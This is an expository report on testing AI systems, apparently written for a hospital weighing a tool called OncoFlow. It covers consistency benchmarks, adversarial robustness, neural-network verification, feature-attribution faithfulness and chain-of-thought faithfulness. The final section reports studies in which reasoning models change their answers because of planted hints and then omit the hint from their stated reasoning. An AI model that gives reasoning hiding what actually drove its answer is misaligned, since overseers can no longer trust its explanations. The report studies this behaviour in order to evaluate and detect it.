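*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that Google researchers built to measure consistency on easy questions. They began with elementary mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media, identified 23 basic skills, and wrote new questions that each tested one skill. A question qualified only if it was easy to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries. One question shows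 a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

The finished exam has 544 questions covering 20 of the skills, in families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family consists of one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. The researchers tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, and reached 100% on a measure that gives credit for any success in four tries. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%. The weakest model's scores on the lenient and strict measures differed by 80 percentage points.

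Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols, so a buyer can't assume that a slower, more expensive setting will fix these errors.

Kelly and colleagues picked questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so the 85.8% figure does not estimate how often a leading model fails at easy tasks in general. The exam also consists of single questions answered without tools, so the results may not apply to a model that can zoom in on a picture or run code.

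The design is still useful to a hospital. It could take 136 real letters, make three new versions of each (one on another template, one with the abbreviations spelt out, one with the paragraphs reordered) and run OncoFlow four times on every original and new version. That would produce 2,176 outputs and a good measure of consistency. Using 2,176 as the sample size in the rule of three would be a mistake, however, because the outputs come from only 136 patients' letters.

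### Tests with damaged and hostile inputs

Rewriting letters is a mild robustness test. Harsher tests add typing errors, remove pages or, like AI Verify's toolkit, blur images. A tester can increase the damage in steps and record the accuracy at each step to see roughly where the system stops being usable, but only for the kinds of damage the tester thought of.

Adversarial tests, such as AI Verify's boundary attack, search for failures. Projected gradient descent is another such test, common for image classifiers. The tester's program uses the model's parameters to calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the error. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than an agreed limit, and repeats. If the classifier's answer changes, the tester has found an adversarial example, which often looks the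 same to a person as the original image.

If the search fails, the tester knows only that this method, with this limit and this number of steps, found nothing. An annual competition for programs that check neural networks provides some evidence of how reliable such a result is. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, looks for failures by projected gradient descent before it tries anything else. In the 2026 competition, one set of 60 problems included failing inputs that the set's organisers had hidden from standard attacks. SuperSimple found none of them, while the winning program, α,β-CROWN, found failing inputs in 45 of the 60 problems.

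On 1,080 problems about small text classifiers, with nothing deliberately hidden, SuperSimple found failing inputs in 662. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner also found failing inputs in 662 and proved that the other 418 had none. A simple attack can therefore be very effective on one network and miss almost everything on another, and a tester who has only the attack's result may not know which has happened. It is better to try several attacks, including some designed for the particular system, since a real attacker would do the same.

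### Proving things about a neural network

A proof can cover every input in a range, including those that no tester tries. The simplest method carries lower and upper bounds through the network, one unit at a time. Take a unit that calculates

*y* = ReLU(2*a* − *b*)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose *a* can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and *b* anything from 0.1 to 0.3.

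1. Doubling *a* gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.
2. Subtracting *b* takes away at most 0.3 and at least 0.1, so 2*a* − *b* lies between 0.5 and 1.1.
3. The whole range is positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and *y* lies in [0.5, 1.1].

If the system sounds an alarm whenever *y* is above 0.4, this proves that the alarm will sound for all the infinitely many combinations of *a* and *b* in these ranges. With a threshold of 0.6, the claim is false, because *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.3 give *y* = 0.5.

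With more units, the bounds become looser than they need to be. Suppose the next unit calculates *y* − *a*, and the developer wants to prove that the result is never negative. Combining the lowest *y* with the highest *a* gives 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the proof fails. But *y* increases with *a*, so *y* can't be at its lowest while *a* is at its highest, and the true minimum is 0.1.

Programs deal with this partly by splitting the range. When *a* is between 0.4 and 0.5, *y* is at least 0.5, so *y* − *a* is at least 0. When *a* is between 0.5 and 0.6, *y* is at least 0.7, so *y* − *a* is at least 0.1. Together, these two results prove the claim. On a real network, a program may need to split the problem a huge number of times, and it can run out of time before finding either a proof or a failing input.

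The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a failing input. The table gives the best result by any single program on six of the problem sets. α,β-CROWN had the best result in every row except the 200-class photographs, where another program found one more failing input.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove | Proved | Failing input found | Unsettled |
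|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice meets written requirements over ranges of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small text classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate behaves sensibly as sensor readings change | 45 | 17 | 0 |
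| Road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of the pixels do not alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 was the largest network in the scored sets whose sizes the organisers list. The winner solved all 18 problems on that network but failed on nine about much smaller road-sign classifiers, so size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Even so, language models are often much larger than VGG-16, with billions of parameters. One set in the competition covers vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models. Because such networks are hard to verify, its proposers kept them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

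Networks that are easier to prove things about also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report both ordinary and certified accuracy for a set of image classifiers trained to make such proofs possible. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a program can prove that no change within the limit would alter the answer.

| Test images and limit on the change to each pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
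|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 of the brightness range | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The networks in the CIFAR-10 rows have the same design but were trained to withstand changes of different sizes. Ordinary accuracy was 26 percentage points lower at the larger limit than at the smaller one. Because of the timeouts, the true share of robust images in the top row could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6%.

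### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property that someone has stated mathematically. A proof that small pixel changes don't alter the label a network gives a road sign would not cover fog, a rotated camera or a sticker on the sign. It also wouldn't show that the label is right. If a network wrongly labels a tumour benign, a program may well be able to prove that the network would give the same wrong label under every small change to the scan.

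Some written properties cover less than they seem to. One set of problems in the competition addresses a realistic concern, the movement of an indoor robot's camera. But the movements covered include shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre, and a proof about shifts that small is no evidence about a robot that bumps into a chair. For the text classifiers, another model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers a region that contains the numbers for some paraphrases. A new paraphrase might fall outside the region, and a point inside it where the classifier fails might not correspond to any real sentence.

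The programs also make mistakes. The competition's organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner. Vibecheck, which two researchers created over two months mostly with an AI coding tool, came second with none. The organisers could compare many programs and check failing inputs by running the network, but a hospital or regulator that receives one proof from one program has nothing to compare it with. The organisers therefore hope to eventually require programs to produce proofs that other software can check.

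Rounding can also cause problems, because many proof methods treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and different software may round differently. Near the boundary between two answers, this can change the result.

Randomised smoothing offers a statistical guarantee for networks that are too large for these proofs. The developer adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and uses the most common answer. Two similar inputs produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so if one answer wins by a wide margin for the original input, it must also win for inputs close to it. When the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the winning answer's true share of the votes is at least *q*, the answer cannot change within a distance of

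σ × Φ⁻¹(*q*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*q*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *q* of the area to its left, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

Suppose the developer first fixes "stop sign" as the answer to check, then runs the model on 1,000 new noisy copies of the image, and it labels them all "stop sign". By the rule of three, the true share of noisy copies labeled "stop sign" is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives Φ⁻¹(*q*) ≈ 2.75. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, the certified distance is about 0.69. That would allow one pixel value to change by 0.69, or 10,000 to change by about 0.007 each.

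Unlike a proof that carries bounds through the network, this guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the developer can reduce by running more copies. It applies only to the system that takes the vote, so it no longer holds if the manufacturer ships the plain network to save computing time. But the developer needs only the network's outputs, so the method works on networks of any size. Some competition entrants make a similar compromise. NNV, for example, can switch to a statistical method that handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

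Neither kind of guarantee would be easy to apply to OncoFlow as a whole, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a good treatment suggestion. Proofs are more practical for small parts of the system. The people who proposed the text-classifier problems suggest using verified classifiers to screen inputs before a larger model receives them. A hospital could then have a proof that covers the filter within its written limits, but it would still have to estimate the larger model's error rate from a sample of letters.

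## Tests of whether a feature attribution reflects the model

Feature attributions are meant to show which words in a letter led OncoFlow to its output, which an error rate does not show. SHAP and LIME, the two best-known ways to calculate them, need only a model's inputs and outputs, so an outside tester can use them without seeing inside the model. But they produce a list of numbers whether or not it reflects what the model did, so the tester needs a way to check it.

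### How SHAP and LIME work

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. They based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on their teammates. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of relapse from two features, tumour grade (A) and a blood marker (B). The prediction is 0.2 with neither feature, 0.5 with A, 0.3 with B and 0.9 with both. Together the features add 0.7, but A adds 0.3 without B and 0.6 with B. SHAP therefore averages each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features could be added.

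| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

With *n* features, the attribution for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are present. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. In the example, *S* is either empty or contains the other feature, and the bracket is ½ in both cases. Ten features form about 1,000 possible sets and thirty form over a billion, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of sets.

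LIME makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. Suppose LIME gives the patient's full record a weight of 1, the two records with one feature missing a weight of ½ each, and the empty record a weight of ¼. The best fit then gives attributions of 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B. SHAP and LIME therefore give slightly different attributions for the same four predictions, even though both are calculated correctly.

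The linear model predicts 0.87 for this patient, and the real model predicts 0.9. The gap can be much larger for a complicated model, so *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) recommends checking how closely the linear model matches the original near the input. LIME chooses its copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations. SHAP was more stable than LIME in the experiments in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

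Neither method's list shows that 0.3 of this patient's risk appears only when A and B occur together. The prediction would fall by 0.6 without A, but a doctor might read SHAP's 0.45 as the size of that drop.

### What it means to remove a feature

The calculation needs a prediction for a patient with no tumour grade, and most models can't accept a missing value. SHAP usually fills in values from the training data and averages the resulting predictions. Other methods use a fixed filler, such as a black pixel or an empty word. Researchers call the filler a baseline.

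An attribution is a comparison with a baseline. If a model adds 0.01 to the risk for each year of age, a 70-year-old patient's age gets +0.10 against a baseline of 60 and −0.10 against a baseline of 80. Both numbers are right, but a chart that omits the baseline could mislead people in either direction.

Filling in values can also create impossible records. If a program changes a pregnant patient's sex to male and leaves the rest of the record alone, the model has to make a prediction for a pregnant man. The training data probably contained no such record, so the prediction may be close to arbitrary, but the average still includes it like any other prediction.

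### Deleting and inserting features

The most common test of faithfulness also removes features:

1. Rank the features by their attributions.
2. Remove the top feature and record the model's score for its original answer.
3. Continue down the list and plot the scores.

If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly as features are removed. In the relapse example, removing A first takes the score from 0.9 to 0.3, while removing B first only takes it to 0.5, so a method that ranks A first does better on this test. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order, and the score should rise quickly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

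For text, researchers often use two simpler measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the tester deletes the top-ranked words, and sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only those words. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For a third measure, infidelity, the tester randomly changes the input, uses the attributions to predict how the output will change, and averages the squared errors. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

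A made-up example shows how this happens. A model starts every letter's urgency score at 0.1, adds 0.6 if the letter contains "metastatic" or "stage IV" or both, and adds 0.2 if it contains "weight loss". A letter with all three phrases scores 0.9. Two explanations each name one phrase as the most important.

| Phrase named | Score with only this phrase | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
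|---|---|---|---|---|
| "metastatic" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| "weight loss" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Sufficiency favours "metastatic" and comprehensiveness favours "weight loss". Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object to deletion tests for the same reason. When either of two features is enough for the prediction, removing one leaves the prediction unchanged, so the test treats that feature as useless.

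The choice of filler also strongly affects how attribution methods rank on deletion and insertion tests, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows. One response is to test the fillers first. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) did this in *DocXEval* for models that read a document's text, layout and images together. They tried combinations of fillers for the different kinds of input, replaced 10% to 80% of the features at random, and measured how well the model still worked with each combination.

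A bigger weakness is that the damaged inputs are unlike anything the model saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect on ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, which got 76.68% of ordinary test images right. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same kind of damage got 63.53% right. Most of the information was still in the images, so the first network had failed mainly because the damage was unfamiliar. A deletion test cannot separate that effect from the loss of important pixels.

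### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore built retraining into the test, which they named RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). They used each attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. They then trained new networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy. The better the ranking, the further accuracy should fall, and it should at least fall further than it does with randomly chosen pixels.

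The study tested 18 methods and variants on three image collections, with five networks trained on each of 540 altered datasets. Three basic methods did worse than choosing pixels at random, at every level of removal: gradients (how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly), Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image) and Guided Backprop (which discards the negative signals). All three had looked effective in the test without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many maps made from noisy copies of the image, did far better than random choice.

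ROAR has a different weakness, because the tester measures the accuracy of new networks rather than the one being explained. If the original model relied entirely on one blood marker and a second marker carries the same information, a new model trained without the first learns to use the second and is just as accurate. The test then counts the correct attribution as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide the effect of removal until all of them are gone, and suggest looking for a sharp drop in accuracy when a larger share of features is removed.

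*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the test persistently favours blurry maps, which may partly explain why the two winning methods did well. Another obstacle is that a hospital has neither the training data nor the computing budget to retrain a supplier's model even once.

### Randomising the model's weights

A test that takes less work is to randomize the model's weights and check whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. They then checked the classifiers' saliency maps, which are attributions overlaid on the image. If a map looks the same after all the weights have been randomized, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

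In a second check, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training data, but did no better than chance on new images. If a map is faithful to the model, the map for such a network should differ from the map for one trained on the correct labels.

Gradients passed both checks, as did GradCAM, a coarser method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed as the researchers randomized the network, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative values in its maps stopped resembling the original almost at once. Someone judging the maps by eye would have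 missed this because the outline of a bird stayed visible even after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

Passing these checks proves little. A program that used the model's weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because its output would change completely with the weights. A failure may also depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed. The checks are still worth running on a new method because they are quick and can reveal that its output doesn't depend on the model.

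### Planting a known cause

All these tests are indirect because nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary model. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a bird classifier may rely on the trees behind the bird, so a map that highlights the trees could be right. The paper instead uses images of simple shapes drawn on busy backgrounds, where only the shape can determine the class.

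Putting a cause in the data doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes data in which the labels depend on features A and B, but features C and D closely follow A and B. An accurate model may use C and D instead, and a tester who expects A and B would then mark a faithful explanation as wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of flaw in earlier benchmarks, including the one in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019).

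Their own design avoids the problem by making everything except the planted cause useless:

1. Collect photographs of two bird species that are easy to confuse.
2. Give each photograph a new label by the toss of a coin, so that the bird no longer predicts the label.
3. Alter part of every photograph that has one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring it.
4. Train a network, and keep it if its accuracy is over 95%, which it can only reach by using the alteration.
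5. Measure how much of the attribution falls in the region where alterations can appear.

The share of attribution inside the region should be close to 100%. Of 100 networks, 70 were accurate enough, and none of the five attribution methods consistently came near that share. SHAP was the best, with an average of 69%, but the region covered 40% of the picture on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. Results were often worse for photographs without the watermark. The network recognised these by the watermark's absence, which is hard to show on a map.

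They also tested attention weights, which are numbers inside some language networks that people often read as a measure of each word's importance. In a set of beer reviews with random labels, they changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so the articles were the only clue to the label. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

A watermark is much simpler than the features most real models rely on, so a method could pass this test and still fail on a model that weighs dozens of subtle signals. Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that their explanation tool finds it before using the tool on the real model.

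### Results from newer benchmarks

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that they knew exactly how each network worked. Each network has one awkward behaviour. In one, a second feature can cancel the effect of the first, much as a normal temperature is less reassuring when a patient has recently taken a fever-reducing drug. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt.

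The table shows some of the results. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, while feature ablation removes one feature at a time. The errors are squared differences from the correct attributions, so lower is better. The last column is the share of the attribution on the trigger word.

| Method | Error, cancelling features | Error, interacting features | Error, logical AND | Share on trigger word |
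|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 67% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 14% |
| LIME (plain linear fit) | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 37% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 4% |
| Feature ablation | not tested | not tested | not tested | 100% |

All the methods did well on a network that only adds up its features. On the harder networks, the two Shapley estimates differed so much that a report of "SHAP values" is incomplete unless it names the program and its settings. Integrated Gradients was perfect on two of the hand-built networks and nearly useless on the language model. Lee and colleagues suggest it did poorly there because it moves gradually from a baseline to the input, and nothing lies halfway between two words. The language model was an easy test for feature ablation, since the fixed response depends on a single word. On another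 version of the language model, which responds less reliably to the trigger word, no method put more than 8% of the attribution on that word.

The benchmark also exposed a bug in Captum, a popular library of explanation tools. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, had an error of 62.9 on one hand-built network. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum applying a correction at the wrong stage. Moving the correction to the right stage reduced the error to zero.

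*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features inside a language model (patterns in its internal activity) rather than to words. It compared the attributions of 116 such features with the changes in output when researchers strengthened or weakened each one. In one of its two set-ups, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effect, where 1 would be perfect, and −0.05 for its direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. SHAP therefore gave a rough idea there of which features mattered, but not of whether they pushed the output up or down.

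### Disagreement between methods and between metrics

A tester with a real model usually has no planted cause to check against, and may run several methods hoping they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such tools. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

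The researchers based six measures on the interviewees' complaints. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. If two top-five lists share four features but only one is in the same position in both, feature agreement is 0.8 and rank agreement is 0.2. Other measures compare the signs of the attributions or the order of the features the user cares about.

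They then compared six methods on tables, news text and photographs. On the news text, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large patches, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Methods appeared to agree more on a table of criminal defendants, partly because it has only seven features. Any two top-five lists must then share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6.

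In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with such tools and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree. People would then not have to choose, but two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

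Some disagreement between attribution methods is harmless, because a gradient and a comparison with a baseline measure different things. Faithfulness metrics can't settle the rest, because they also give conflicting results. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on 17 metrics, using four models and eight document collections. Several of the faithfulness and simplicity metrics agreed moderately to strongly with one another, but the infidelity and monotonicity metrics gave unreliable results. Occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records the change in output, was the most faithful method overall. It may have had an advantage, since many faithfulness tests also cover parts of the input.

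*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) concludes that nobody can reliably compare a method's score in one paper with a rival method's score in another, because researchers use different fillers, datasets and thresholds.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right test depends on what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit, which has to list the principal reasons. They examined a bank's proposal to choose the reasons with a version of SHAP, and found that the law and its purpose justified some of the proposal's choices but did not settle others. A hospital could choose its test in the same way. If it wants to know whether OncoFlow would have made the same suggestion without a certain phrase, it should test by deleting phrases and does not need to test sufficiency.

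### What Quantus and OpenXAI measure

Two free toolkits let testers run many of these metrics without programming them. Quantus has over 30 metrics, which *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists in six groups. OpenXAI covers fewer properties but comes with data on subjects such as credit and heart disease, models trained on that data, and public leaderboards.

| Property | What the metrics measure | Toolkit |
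|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the output changes as the attributions predict | Both |
| Robustness or stability | Whether the explanation stays similar after a tiny change to the input | Both |
| Localisation | Whether the attribution falls inside an area that a person has marked | Quantus |
| Complexity | Whether a few features receive most of the attribution | Quantus |
| Randomisation | Whether the explanation changes when the model's weights do | Quantus |
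| Axioms | Whether the numbers obey rules such as adding up to the change in output | Quantus |
| Fairness | Whether explanations are equally faithful and stable for different groups | OpenXAI |

Only some of these tests help show whether an explanation reflects the model. Localisation is closer to a test of plausibility, because if a model relies on the background, a faithful map will score badly. Stability has a similar problem, since an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable whatever the model does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods built to obey the adding-up rule pass it trivially, so the rule is no use for comparing them.

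*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) advises against judging explanations by faithfulness metrics alone, given the doubts about them. A tester should probably choose two or three metrics that suit the purpose and report all the settings. With more than 30 metrics available, a supplier could easily find a few on which its explanations score well.

### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues examine whether attributions help a user tell if a small change in a feature would raise or lower the model's prediction. They prove that attributions from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods, even when calculated perfectly, may be no more help than guessing.

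For example, suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from one feature, the dose of a drug. It predicts a risk of 0.6 for a patient on 50 mg, and its average prediction over the training data is 0.4. SHAP must give the dose an attribution of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. The attribution is the same whether the predicted risk is rising, falling or flat at 50 mg, as long as the average prediction is still 0.4. A doctor who took +0.2 to mean that a lower dose would reduce the predicted risk could therefore be wrong.

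The theorem covers every rule for reading the answer off the attribution. If a rule is sure to recognise a falling curve at least 80% of the time, there is also some rising curve that it will call falling at least 80% of the time. The result holds under these conditions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and when a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends on its own effect alone.
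- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any way near the input and differently elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size are.
- The baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The user has only the attribution to go on, and the rule has to work for every model of that type.

The last condition is demanding, so attributions might work better on the models people train in practice. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images.

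SHAP's calculations are still correct despite the theorem. In the relapse example, 0.45 is still A's average contribution compared with the baseline. Attributions do reveal the behaviour of a linear model, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user can also test the model directly by running it at 45 mg and 55 mg. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if a model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether it is sensitive to a group of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate over 90%. That many runs is practical for a small model that reads a table, but takes a lot of computation for a large language model.

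*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a result that is bleaker in one respect, because it applies to very simple functions when their features are correlated. It also offers a way around this by scoring groups of features instead of single ones. For the letter with "metastatic" and "stage IV", one score for the pair would avoid dividing the credit between two phrases that serve the same purpose.

### Using a model that people can read

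Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, drew a more radical conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that a post hoc explanation must be wrong in places, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. She also disputed that black boxes are generally more accurate than interpretable models, at least on tables whose columns have a clear meaning. One of her examples uses three short rules to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, based on age, sex and number of past offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret.

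The usual objection to using a readable model instead is that it would be less accurate. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks often outperform simpler ones, which is why people want post hoc explanations. The objection is strongest for images and free text, where no short list of rules comes close to a neural network's accuracy. For tabular data, a developer can test whether it holds by training both kinds of model and comparing them on the same test set. If a readable model is nearly as accurate, the developer of a high-stakes system should need a good reason to use anything else.

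A model with an interpretable structure can still give a misleading explanation. Zhou and colleagues tested models that first select some words from a text and then classify it using only those words, so no other words can affect the classification. In reviews where only half of the articles (words such as "the") were informative, these models often selected uninformative articles too, so a reader could not have told from the selection which articles mattered.

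*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to bring some of these benefits to language models. It calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effect of a stated set of input changes within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered inputs with those changes. For example, removing words gives more meaningful results if the model was trained on text with missing words. The developer has to plan for this from the start, so a hospital that buys a finished product can't add it later.

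OncoFlow probably needs a language model to extract facts from letters, but its developer could write much of the matching between facts and guidelines as explicit rules. A doctor could then read the rules behind each suggestion and check the extracted facts against the letter, without needing an attribution for either step.

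## Tests of the reasons that language models give

Suppose a doctor asks OncoFlow's language model why it recorded a penicillin allergy, and it writes that the GP's letter mentions a rash after amoxicillin. This explanation is easier to read than a chart of SHAP values, but it is not a record of the model's calculation. The model generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has learned from human writing what a good reason for recording an allergy looks like, so it can write one whether or not that reason affected what it extracted.

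An explanation that comes after the answer can't have influenced it. Reasoning models write out their steps first, in a chain of thought, and each word becomes input for the words that follow, so the steps can affect the answer. But sometimes the model would have given the same answer without them, and the steps only justify it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes producing such justifications on purpose by giving models the correct answer and telling them to write convincing steps that lead to it.

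Evaluators can test whether a model's reasoning steps affect its answer by altering those steps. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or added mistakes to it, and found that the effect on the answers varied a lot between tasks. If the answer changes, the steps had some influence, but they may still leave out other influences on the answer.

### The hint experiment

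To look for omissions, researchers add an influence of their own:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

One cue in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reads "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C." Other cues put the answer in metadata around the question or in what looks like grading code.

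Suppose the model switches its answer on 60 of 200 questions and mentions the cue in 15 of those cases, or 25%. Some of these switches happen by chance. If the model also moves to the same option on 6 questions when the tester repeats them without a cue, only about 54 switches are due to the cue, and the rate is closer to 28%. A low rate is good evidence that the reasoning leaves out factors that affected the answer, but a high rate is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the model could mention this cue and omit others.

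Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this test design to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased prompts by, for example, adding an answer from a supposed expert. The bias changed the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a doctor can't assume that a long explanation is complete.

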